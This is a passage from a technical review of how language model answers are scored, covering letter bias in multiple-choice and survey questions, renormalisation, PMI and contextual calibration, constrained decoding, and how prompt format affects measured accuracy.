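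A lower bias score does not prove that the model is choosing by content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines a common measure, the spread of a model's answers over the letters, pooled over rotations of the options. This score is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, multiplied by how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. A correction can therefore lower the score by spreading inconsistent answers more evenly, even if the model's choice depends on the order as often as before.

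### Reading opinions from the letters

Bias is harder to notice in opinion surveys, because there is no correct answer to check against. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the US public. They read the probabilities of the option letters, left out the option to refuse, renormalised the rest and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinions. They compared this distribution with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The four base models' answers were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderate politics, and Protestant or Catholic beliefs.

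They also checked the answer mass, which averaged at least 30% for every model, and called this a necessary check that the distributions were not just noise. But with an average of 30%, the mass could still be much lower on many questions. A high answer mass is also not sufficient. In the tests by Wiegreffe and colleagues, GPT-3 curie had a high answer mass but chose among lettered options at near-chance accuracy.

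Some of the letters' probabilities were hidden. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens and AI21's only ten. Santurkar and colleagues gave each missing letter the smaller of two numbers, the total probability of all unreturned tokens and the lowest probability among the returned ones:

$$P(\text{missing letter}) \le \min\left(1 - \sum_{k} p_k,\ \min_k p_k\right)$$

This is an upper bound, since a missing letter's probability cannot exceed either number. It can be far too high when the answer mass is low. Suppose the ten returned tokens have a total probability of 0.70, the least probable has 0.02, and the only letter among them has 0.03. A missing second letter then gets 0.02. Renormalisation gives the two letters 0.6 and 0.4, although the missing letter's true probability could be close to zero.

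*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses a similar procedure with the top 20 tokens. If none of them is a valid letter, it assigns every option the same probability, so the results don't distinguish a model that did not answer from one that gave every option equal probability.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) challenged the whole approach in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and renormalised over the letters in the same way. People's answers are nearly evenly split on some of these questions, such as their sex, and very one-sided on others, such as whether they gave birth in the past year, but a base model's answers were about equally spread out on every question. All the models showed substantial bias toward or away from "A". Depending on the order of the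 options in the question about sex, GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers became almost uniform, regardless of model size. This offers a simple explanation for the earlier result from Santurkar and colleagues. The groups that the base models seemed to represent best, such as moderates and people with low incomes, are those whose own survey answers are closest to uniform. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, gave answers that are among the furthest from uniform. A program that picked letters at random would appear to share the same groups' opinions. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they reordered the options, but this does not rule out the explanation, because Dominguez-Olmedo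 and colleagues found the same trend before and after adjusting for order.

Near-uniform averages do not show that a base model has learned nothing about public opinion. A model that always picks A gets a perfectly uniform average, because every answer appears under A equally often. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the letters by having three base models answer 59 survey questions about economics in free text, as participants in an interview. Another model then matched each response to an option. On one error measure, which accounts for how far apart the options are (for example, on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all"), the base models had average errors of 0.42 to 0.46, compared with 0.58 for a uniform distribution. On a measure that ignores the order of the options, they beat the uniform distribution in only 11 of 21 comparisons. So free text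 revealed some information about opinions, though the models and questions differ from those in the census study.

Instruction-tuned models have a different problem. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that they concentrate their probability on a single option more than their base versions do. Renormalisation cannot restore the missing variety, because the probability is already on the answers. Letter probabilities are also unstable in tuned models. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) varied the order of the options and whether they had letters, then measured how well the simulated answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.76 when the model wrote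 an open response and then classified it.

### Three corrections

Researchers have developed several ways to adjust for answers that are improbable because they are long or unusual. Length normalisation divides an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens $n$:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

It has no effect on the choice between answers of equal length, so it cannot correct a bias among single letters.

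Holtzman and colleagues proposed domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) to deal with surface form competition. It measures how much the question raises an answer's probability:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short text that indicates the kind of answer but leaves out the question. For CommonsenseQA it is "? the answer is:". An unusual wording such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both the numerator and the denominator, so the effect of its rarity largely cancels.

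Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed contextual calibration to correct biases that come from the prompt as well as the answer's wording. GPT-3 tended to repeat answers that were frequent in the solved examples or close to the end of the prompt. It also favoured common words, choosing the category "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a balanced test. To estimate the total bias, the evaluator keeps the whole prompt, including any solved examples, but replaces the test question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". The corrected choice is the answer with the highest value of

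$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{N/A}})}$$

In their example, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being a positive film review. After calibration, a review counts as positive only if its own probability exceeds 61.8%, so a review at 58% would change from positive to negative.

PMI and contextual calibration both divide by a baseline and differ mainly in the text used to compute it. The table applies all the methods to invented probabilities for the question "What is the capital of India?". "New Delhi" has two tokens and each of the other cities has one.

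| | Mumbai | New Delhi | Kolkata | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the question | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.012 | Mumbai |
| Log-probability per token | −3.51 | −2.01 | −4.42 | New Delhi |
| Probability after "Answer:" alone | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | |
| Ratio used by PMI | 50 | 90 | 120 | Kolkata |
| Probability after "Question: N/A Answer:" | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | |
| Ratio used by contextual calibration | 30 | 180 | 60 | New Delhi |

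Renormalising the first row would give Mumbai 0.50, New Delhi 0.30 and Kolkata 0.20, so Mumbai would still win. Each of the three corrections changes the winner. Length normalisation picks New Delhi because "Delhi" is almost certain after "New", which raises the average. PMI picks Kolkata because it is the least probable of the three after "Answer:", so even a modest probability is a large increase. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that, as a side effect, PMI gives an artificially low score to an answer that fits many different questions.

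### When the corrections help

The best method depends on the dataset. Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-3 without giving it solved examples. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in per cent. The column "baseline alone" shows how often the right option was the most probable when the model saw the domain text without the question.

| Dataset | Baseline alone | Plain probability | Length normalisation | PMI |
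|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

Guessing would score about 25% on both OpenbookQA and HellaSwag. On OpenbookQA, the right answers tend to be worded less predictably than the wrong ones, so dividing by the baseline removes a bias against them. On HellaSwag, the baseline alone scores well above chance, so dividing by it discards useful information. Holtzman and colleagues explain that a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and that many of them are odd in themselves. However, PMI still helped on COPA, where the baseline alone scored slightly above chance. At every model size, PMI was the best method or tied for best on at least 62% of the datasets they tested.

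They also suggest why length normalisation works at all. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer may be a rough estimate of how improbable its wording is. If so, length normalisation is a crude version of dividing by a baseline.

Contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on a news classification task from 43.9% to 73.9%, again without solved examples. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model's accuracy after calibration was only 57.8%. The result also depends on which meaningless input is used. On a film review task with one solved example, a smaller GPT-3 model scored 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man."

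A meaningless input can introduce its own bias. In an example from *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model tends to say "yes", possibly because the two texts are identical. This raises the baseline for "yes", so the correction penalises that answer on real questions. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that replacing "N/A" with a random English word improved the overall performance of the base model GPT-J, and that random words from the task's own texts improved it further.

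In the 2023 experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, PMI improved accuracy whenever the prompt did not show the options, which was also when answer mass was very low. But it usually lowered the accuracy of the two strongest tuned models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, which did best when they saw the options. These models may have already put almost all their probability on the listed answers and chosen among them well, so the baseline had little bias to correct and mainly added noise. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend leaving out the options and applying a correction such as PMI for base models, and showing lettered options without a correction for tuned ones. They had no suitable pairs of base and tuned models, so they could not establish whether instruction tuning itself caused the difference.

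### What renormalisation can and cannot recover

Renormalising gives the model's relative preference among the listed strings after one prompt. That preference can be informative even when the listed answers have little total probability, as it was for curie on MMLU questions without options. But renormalising does not recover probability that went to other wordings of an answer. It also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it cannot correct a wrong choice caused by surface form competition or letter bias.

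The baseline corrections can change the order of the answers, but division suits a bias that multiplies an answer's probability by a fixed factor. Subtraction is more appropriate when non-answers such as "A common mistake" add to the probability of a letter. In the lettered Canberra example, subtracting the 0.048 contributed by the article from the probability of "A" leaves 0.008 for A and 0.032 for B, which renormalise to the correct 0.20 and 0.80. Zhao and colleagues found that subtracting the baseline worked better than division when they calibrated the whole vocabulary for open-ended generation, but worse for classification. At low answer mass, subtraction is also very sensitive to errors in the baseline. If the researcher estimated the article's contribution as 0.03 instead of 0.048, B's share would drop from 0.80 to 0.55.

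None of these methods tests the assumption that the ratio would stay the same if the model were answering. To test it, the researcher has to raise the answer mass and measure the ratio again. If Canberra's share stays near 0.75 as the answer mass rises from 0.04 to 0.9, the original figure was a good guide to the model's choice. If the share changes substantially, either the first measurement was misleading or the method of raising the answer mass altered the model's preference.

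## Does constrained decoding solve it?

Constrained decoding makes a model write a permitted answer by forbidding, at each step, every token that would break the required format. Unlike renormalising over a list, it works when there are too many permitted answers to score one by one, such as all whole numbers. But it does not make the model treat the text as a question. When answers have several tokens, it can also favour one permitted answer over another that the model would be more likely to write without the constraint.

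### Masking one token at a time

Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer. It sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), rescales the rest to sum to one, and uses them to pick the next token. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser takes a formal grammar and the text written so far, and returns the permitted tokens. The program can take the most probable of these or sample one.

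For one-token answers such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", constrained decoding has only one step, so rescaling the probabilities of the permitted tokens is the same as renormalisation. It therefore depends on the same assumption about the ratio between those probabilities.

For longer answers, the program rescales at every step. Call the total probability of the permitted tokens at one step the allowed mass. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that a complete valid answer $y$ then has the probability

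$$P_C(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\prod_k A_k(y)}$$

where $A_k(y)$ is the allowed mass just before the $k$-th token of that answer. Renormalisation divides every answer by the same number, the answer mass. Constrained decoding divides each answer by the allowed mass along its own path, which can differ from one answer to the next.

### How masking can reverse a preference

Suppose the valid answers are "New York" and "Paris". The first token is "New" with probability 0.10 or "Paris" with probability 0.05, and "York" follows "New" with probability 0.20. For simplicity, this example leaves out the token that ends the answer.

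| | New York | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole string | 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share after renormalisation | 29% | 71% |
| Allowed mass along the path | 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Share under constrained decoding | 67% | 33% |

The model is more likely to write "Paris" than "New York", but constrained decoding picks "New York" twice as often as "Paris". This happens because 80% of the probability after "New" goes to other words, such as "Delhi" or "Orleans". Once the program has chosen "New", it excludes those words and gives all of their probability to "York". Greedy constrained decoding has the same problem, since it takes "New" first and can then only continue with "York".

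The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 are equally probable, so each should appear 1/17 of the time, or about 6%. Constrained decoding writes 00000 half the time, because half of its outputs start with 0 and the only valid way to continue is with four more 0s.

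### Recovering the probabilities of whole answers

If the answer set is small, the evaluator can avoid this distortion by scoring each complete string and renormalising. For a large set, the simplest correct method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every invalid output. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that the expected number of attempts per valid output is one divided by the probability of a valid output. In the New York example that probability is 0.07, so the method needs about 14 attempts on average. Guo and colleagues measured an answer mass on one set of prompts so small that rejection sampling would take impractically long.

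Park and colleagues proposed a faster approach in 2024, called grammar-aligned decoding. It multiplies each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a valid answer. For "New" this gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and for "Paris" it gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, which restores the correct ratio. These chances aren't known in advance, so they have to be estimated. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes how Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds, through sampling, continuations that lead to invalid text.

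This learning is slow. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took up to 20 times as long as plain masking. They instead trained a small model to predict, from the state of the parser and the candidate token, whether the output will end up valid. Averaged over their grammars, this method's output had a KL divergence from the correct distribution four to five times lower than that of plain masking, and the method took at most 25% longer. However, the small model learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. If a base model almost never writes a valid answer, nearly all of these would be failures, and the small model would have little to learn from.

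Loula and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) had introduced it as a way to control language models. The program writes many answers in parallel with masking and weights each by the product of the allowed mass along its path. With 1,000 answers, about 667 would be "New York" with a weight of 0.03 each, and 333 would be "Paris" with a weight of 0.15 each. The weights total about 20 and 50, which restores the shares of 29% and 71%. Along the way, the program drops partial answers with low weights and copies those with high weights, so it wastes less work on unlikely answers.

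In Loula and colleagues' tests, the correction changed accuracy only modestly. On a planning task with Llama-3.1-8B, masking raised accuracy from 6.3% to 8.6%, and adding the weights lowered it slightly to 8.3%. When the instruction-tuned version translated questions into database queries, masking raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and adding the weights raised it to 59.7%. They suggest that the distortion may be milder in formal languages like these than in ordinary text.

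*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to fit the grammar, which improved greedy constrained decoding by 9.8 points on average. This may suit a developer, but it changes the model, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to measure the original.

### The argument that masking cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues argue that masking cannot reduce the chance of a correct answer if the constraint permits that answer. In the formula above, the allowed mass is never more than one, so dividing by it either raises the correct answer's probability or leaves it unchanged. Greedy decoding also keeps any correct answer it would have produced without the mask, because a token that was the most probable in the whole vocabulary is still the most probable after the program removes some of the others.

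The proof is sound, but constrained decoding also raises the probability of wrong answers. Suppose "Paris" is correct. Constrained decoding raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.33, but raises that of "New York" from 0.02 to 0.67. The model now gives the right answer more often, but it is wrong two-thirds of the time. This makes the method unsuitable for anyone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and misleading for a researcher who wants to know which answer is more likely without the constraint.

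The proof also holds the prompt and any earlier reasoning fixed, and it counts an answer as correct only if it appears in the required form. A base model often doesn't answer in that form. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that Olmo-3-7B often reached the right answer only after writing other text. Constraining the model to answer immediately would prevent it from writing the text in which it worked out the answer.

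### What eleven models showed

Nguyen and colleagues tested the argument on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GSM8K and LastLetter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. In some tests the model had to reason inside JSON, a data format with named fields in braces. In others it reasoned in ordinary text, and the constraint applied only to the final answer.

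They separated constraints on format from constraints that rule out impossible answers. On LastLetter, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format did not change the score, but requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0%. This gain of 17.4 points was the largest they reported from excluding invalid answers.

Some of the corrected answers had been wrong only in form, such as "h e n e" instead of "hene". In others, the model had listed the letters correctly in its reasoning but dropped one in the answer, writing "oya" for "oyaa". The four-letter rule corrected both kinds of error, but it also gave the model information about the answer. Restricting a model to the options of a multiple-choice question also gives it information, because the restriction rules out wrong answers the model might otherwise have chosen.

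Another part of the gain came from making answers readable to the scoring program. When Gemma2-9B had to reason inside JSON, it scored 0% on GSM8K without masking and 86.7% with it. The program could parse only 0.2% of the unmasked outputs, compared with all of the masked ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted even correct JSON as a failure if the model wrapped it in code-block markers, because the prompt had not asked for them.

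An output can also be readable but wrong. On a version of LastLetter with eight names, a format constraint made all of Llama3-8B's JSON outputs readable, up from none, but its accuracy rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the losses in earlier studies came mostly from comparing different prompts and output formats. For example, when SmolLM3-3B had to reason inside JSON, it solved 0.2% of the LastLetter problems both with and without masking. When it reasoned in ordinary text first, it solved 53.6%. Since the mask made no difference, the loss must have come from the request to reason inside JSON.

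### Studies that report harm

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) credits Tam and colleagues with documenting in 2024 that models lose accuracy when they have to produce structured output. Many researchers then looked for the cause in the masking. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, warned that structured generation can restrict a model's reasoning.

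Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the strongest recent evidence that masking itself is harmful. They tested six instruction-tuned models on MATH-500 with a plain prompt, a prompt asking for JSON, and the JSON prompt plus masking. The table combines these results with their separate test of prompting alone, in which an answer counted only if it was correct and valid JSON.

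| Model size | Plain prompt, any correct answer | JSON prompt, any correct answer | JSON prompt, correct and valid | JSON prompt with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

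If any correct answer counts, asking for JSON lowers scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowers them by a further 9 to 28. If the answer must also be in valid JSON, masking makes almost no difference, and slightly improves four of the six scores. This largely explains the apparent conflict with Nguyen and colleagues, whose argument concerns the stricter standard. That standard suits software that can only use valid JSON. A researcher who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem should count any correct answer, and by that standard masking lowers scores substantially here.

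The scoring rule can matter even more. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), GPT-4o wrapped its GSM8K outputs in code-block markers under one prompt, so none of them was valid JSON. A more flexible program found the correct answer in 95.7% of them.

Reddy and colleagues blame low allowed mass. At each step, masking shifts the model's distribution by a KL divergence of $\ln(1/A)$, where $A$ is the allowed mass, and these divergences add up over the answer. But a large divergence does not by itself mean a worse choice. In the Canberra example, the divergence is $\ln 25$, or 3.2 nats, yet Canberra is still three times as probable as Sydney.

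A second part of their explanation is more convincing. Forcing the model to write improbable formatting puts it in an unusual context, which can change what it predicts next. In their example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and could write only a JSON object containing the answer. It wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. The model needed room to work out the solution, and when it could write a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. Methods such as ASAp would not fix this error, because every valid output begins with the same formatting and those tokens cancel when the method compares one answer with another.

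In Reddy and colleagues' main tests, letting models write a draft before the constrained answer improved every score. The 1B model's score on GSM8K rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues also recovered most of the lost accuracy by having models answer freely and then reformat their answers in a separate step.

Lee and colleagues disagree with Reddy and colleagues about how much masking typically lowers accuracy, although both studies tried to count correct answers in any format. Across the six open models that Lee and colleagues tested, average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a particular format, and 55.7% with masking as well. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving accuracy. These averages cover four formats and three tasks. For mathematics in JSON, the combination that Reddy and colleagues studied, masking lowered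 accuracy by a further 10.9 points for SmolLM3-3B and 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B, but had almost no effect on two of the other models. The size of the loss therefore depends on the model and the format.

A higher score under constrained decoding does not necessarily mean that the model reasons better. In the study, SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on a set of four-option science questions in free text, below the 25% expected from guessing, and 28.0% with masked JSON. Lee and colleagues attribute such gains to restricting the output to valid letters.

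A constraint can also do harm by excluding correct answers. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) tested models that translate sentences into formal representations. Constraints helped on average but lowered accuracy in some settings, because the grammars came from the training examples and did not cover everything in the test. *Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) reports a similar problem in code generation, where rules that reject some valid programs can make the model's code less likely to work. Nguyen and colleagues show a milder version with film reviews. When they asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points.

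Constrained decoding may change which items a model gets wrong even when overall accuracy barely changes. *Combining Constrained and Unconstrained Decoding via Boosting* (2025) found that the errors a model makes with and without constraints tend to be complementary. A similar score is therefore weak evidence that the constraint did not change the model's answers.

### Base models compared with their tuned versions

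Most of this evidence comes from models that already follow instructions. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions and concluded that base models often benefit from constrained decoding, while tuned models often lose accuracy. The table gives their results on SQuAD, in which the model answers questions about a passage. The "plain prompt" columns are for runs that enforced JSON but used the prompt written for free text.

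| Model | Base: free text | Base: JSON | Base: JSON, plain prompt | Tuned: free text | Tuned: JSON | Tuned: JSON, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 75.1% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 56.9% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 12.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% | 57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 4.6% | 81.1% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
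| OLMo-7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 14.8% | 59.4% | 50.6% | 17.4% |

These results only partly support the conclusion. All five tuned models lost accuracy under the constraint, but so did three of the five base models. On average, the base models lost 10 points and the tuned models 8. Only two base models gained on the paper's test of instruction following, and only two on its test of biographical details. Llama3-8B gained on both, rising from 0% to 35.3% on biographical details. Constrained decoding clearly helped this base model, but the results do not show that it helps base models in general.

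The scoring rule also favours free text. On SQuAD, an output counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere in its 64 tokens, so a base model that writes at length has more chances to include it. In a separate test that asked for biographies, the base version of Llama3-8B stated an average of 832 facts per response in free text and 28 in JSON. Some of the base models' apparent losses on SQuAD may therefore be due to shorter outputs.

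The two kinds of model differ most clearly in how much they depend on the prompt. With the plain prompt, the tuned version of Mistral-7B lost less than 3 points, while the base version fell from 71.5% to 4.6%. The program enforced the same JSON format in both cases, so nearly all of the base model's accuracy depended on a prompt that prepared it for that format. Lee and colleagues left masking without format instructions out of their experiments because it produced incoherent output even from instruction-tuned models.

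## Can the prompt make the model perform the task?

Renormalisation and constrained decoding both use the model's probabilities after one fixed prompt. Changing the prompt can make the model much more likely to answer, and it can also change which answer is most likely. The table shows four ways to change the prompt about Australia.

| Change | Resulting prompt |
|---|---|
| add a solved example | "Question: What is the capital of Canada? Answer: Ottawa", then the question about Australia |
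| list the options | the question, then "A. Sydney" and "B. Canberra" |
| use a text frame that an answer completes | "The capital of Australia is the city of" |
| supply the start of the answer | the question, then "Answer: The capital is" |

Researchers often combine these changes, for example by using five solved examples that each list their options.

### How solved examples raise the answer mass

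A base model has to predict how a text continues without being given the type of page it comes from. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) describes a theory by Xie and colleagues in which solved examples are evidence of which task the text contains.

For example, suppose the model gives the Canberra prompt a 0.04 probability of being a quiz with answers, and names one of the two cities if the text is such a quiz but not otherwise. The answer mass is then 0.04, and the odds of a quiz are 1 to 24. If a solved question about Canada is 30 times as likely to appear in a quiz as in other text, adding one raises the odds to 30 to 24 and the answer mass to 0.56. A second such example raises the odds to 900 to 24 and the answer mass to 0.97. Each example adds $\ln 30$, or about 3.4, to the log-odds of a quiz.

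*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports this kind of accumulation in an artificial setting. The researchers trained five transformers to infer a task from examples, and controlled how often an example helped to identify the task. Errors fell as the number of examples grew, and they fell faster when more of the examples were informative.

### What the model takes from the examples

A solved example shows what the questions look like, which answers are possible and where an answer goes, and it pairs one question with its correct answer. Min and colleagues removed these kinds of information one at a time. They tested six language models, five of them base models, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt.

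| Change to the examples | What it removes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| random labels from the label set | the correct pairing | 0 to 5 points lower |
| unrelated sentences as inputs | the kind of question | 3 to 16 points lower in most tests |
| random English words as labels | the set of possible answers | 5 to 16 points lower when the model predicts the label |
| inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | the question-answer format | about the same as no examples, or worse |

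Random labels lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When every label was wrong, the base model GPT-J kept 97% of its improvement on multiple-choice tasks, but its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. Min and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to match inputs with labels during training and used the examples mainly to recognise the task.

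These experiments do not measure answer mass, because the researchers always took the most probable label from the allowed set. Examples with random labels give no information about which label is correct, yet they often improved the model's choice among the labels. So the ratio between the answers can change once the prompt makes the task clear, and a renormalised score from a bare question may underestimate the model's ability.

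However, some of the classification results are weak evidence, because random labels can hardly lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. GPT-2, GPT-J and a third model did no better than guessing on many of the datasets when they had to predict the label directly.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognising a task from learning a new one. They tested three families of untuned models on 16 classification datasets, using examples with correct labels, random labels, or abstract labels such as numbers. In the abstract condition, a film review might be labelled 0 or 1 with no explanation, and the meaning of the numbers changed from prompt to prompt. The model could succeed only by learning from the examples what each number meant.

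With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with ordinary correct ones. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels also grew with model size. This may be why Min and colleagues found such a small gap, since they mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters.

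Other results also suggest that models do use the pairing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the examples, although the examples do not fully override preferences from earlier training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that, during base training, a model's ability to recognise tasks competes with its ability to learn them.

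Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured the contribution of format directly, though only in instruction-tuned models. They sorted outputs into three groups: answers outside the label set, answers in the set but in a form the scoring program could not read, and readable answers. They then counted how many correct answers the prompt's examples added by moving outputs into the readable group, and how many by correcting readable answers that were wrong.

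Most of the improvement came from outputs that became readable. The examples also corrected many answers that were already readable, but they made a similar number of correct answers wrong. Using wrong labels in the examples led to fewer corrections but did not lower the share of readable outputs. An instruction that named the permitted labels worked about as well as examples for three of the four models.

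When the examples in the prompt are about other countries, a correct answer about Australia has to come from the model's training. When a task uses arbitrary labels, a large model may learn the task from the prompt itself, and its score then measures that learning instead of what it knew from training.

### Listing the options and framing the text

Wiegreffe and colleagues found in 2023 that listing the options sharply raises the answer mass. But listing them helps accuracy only if the model can match options to letters. Gu and colleagues observed OLMo-7B-0424 acquiring this skill when they tested it on MMLU throughout its training. At first it scored above chance in the cloze formulation and at chance with lettered options. After about 400 billion tokens, its lettered score began to rise and eventually overtook the cloze score.

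The same difference appears between finished models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models tested scored close to chance with lettered options but above chance in the cloze formulation. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with lettered options and only 69.0% in the cloze formulation. Using only one formulation would underestimate either the weak models or the strong ones.

Published scores often don't show which question format was used. A public leaderboard gave Llama2-13B 59.4% and Llama3-8B 60.2% on ARC-Challenge, which suggests the models are about equally good. Meta's figures were 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources used 25 solved examples, but the leaderboard used the cloze formulation and Meta used lettered options.

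The OLMES standard therefore fixes most of the prompt but lets the formulation vary. It specifies the exact wording for ten benchmarks, five solved examples for each, and a method of correcting for the length or rarity of answers. The evaluator runs both formulations and reports the better score. Most tasks use the labels "Question:" and "Answer:". Gu and colleagues remove these labels from the cloze versions of HellaSwag and WinoGrande because the items already read as ordinary text for the model to continue.

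Reporting the better of two scores biases the result slightly upward. At 25% accuracy on 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If a model guesses independently in both formulations, the better score will average about 25.8%. Early scores in a series may also come from the cloze formulation and later ones from lettered options, which can change what the series measures.

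### Which prompts give the clearest signal during training?

OLMES chooses its settings by convention and by the accuracy they produce. Qian and colleagues instead asked which settings best track a model's progress during training. They tested 26 models that differed only in their training data. Each had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They scored 11 saved versions of each model, using a total of 80 tasks across the four languages.

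They varied eight parts of the evaluation:

- the number of solved examples
- the number of prompt wordings
- the task formulation
- the correction for answer length or rarity
- the metric
- the rescaling of task scores
- the averaging across tasks
- the method of generating text

The formulations included a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and scores their full text.

Qian and colleagues judged each combination by three criteria. *Monotonicity* is the rank correlation between a model's score and the amount of training it has had, averaged over models. *Ranking consistency* is the average rank correlation between the orderings of the models at successive points in training, leaving out the earliest part. *Non-randomness* compares the best model's final score with chance:

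$$\text{non-randomness} = \frac{s_{\text{best}} - b}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Here $b$ is the score expected from guessing, and $\hat{\sigma}$ is the typical variation in a model's score over its last five saved versions.

They then compared pairs of setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option won, averaging over the three criteria. Setups with five solved examples beat setups with none in 70% of comparisons, and in 84% on the monotonicity criterion. They repeated the study on three larger models, Olmo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B.

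| Option | Wins, 2B models | Wins, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| answer probability | 93% | 63% |
| accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| cloze formulation | 76% | 61% |
| multiple-choice formulation | 20% | 38% |
| a single prompt wording | 37% | 35% |
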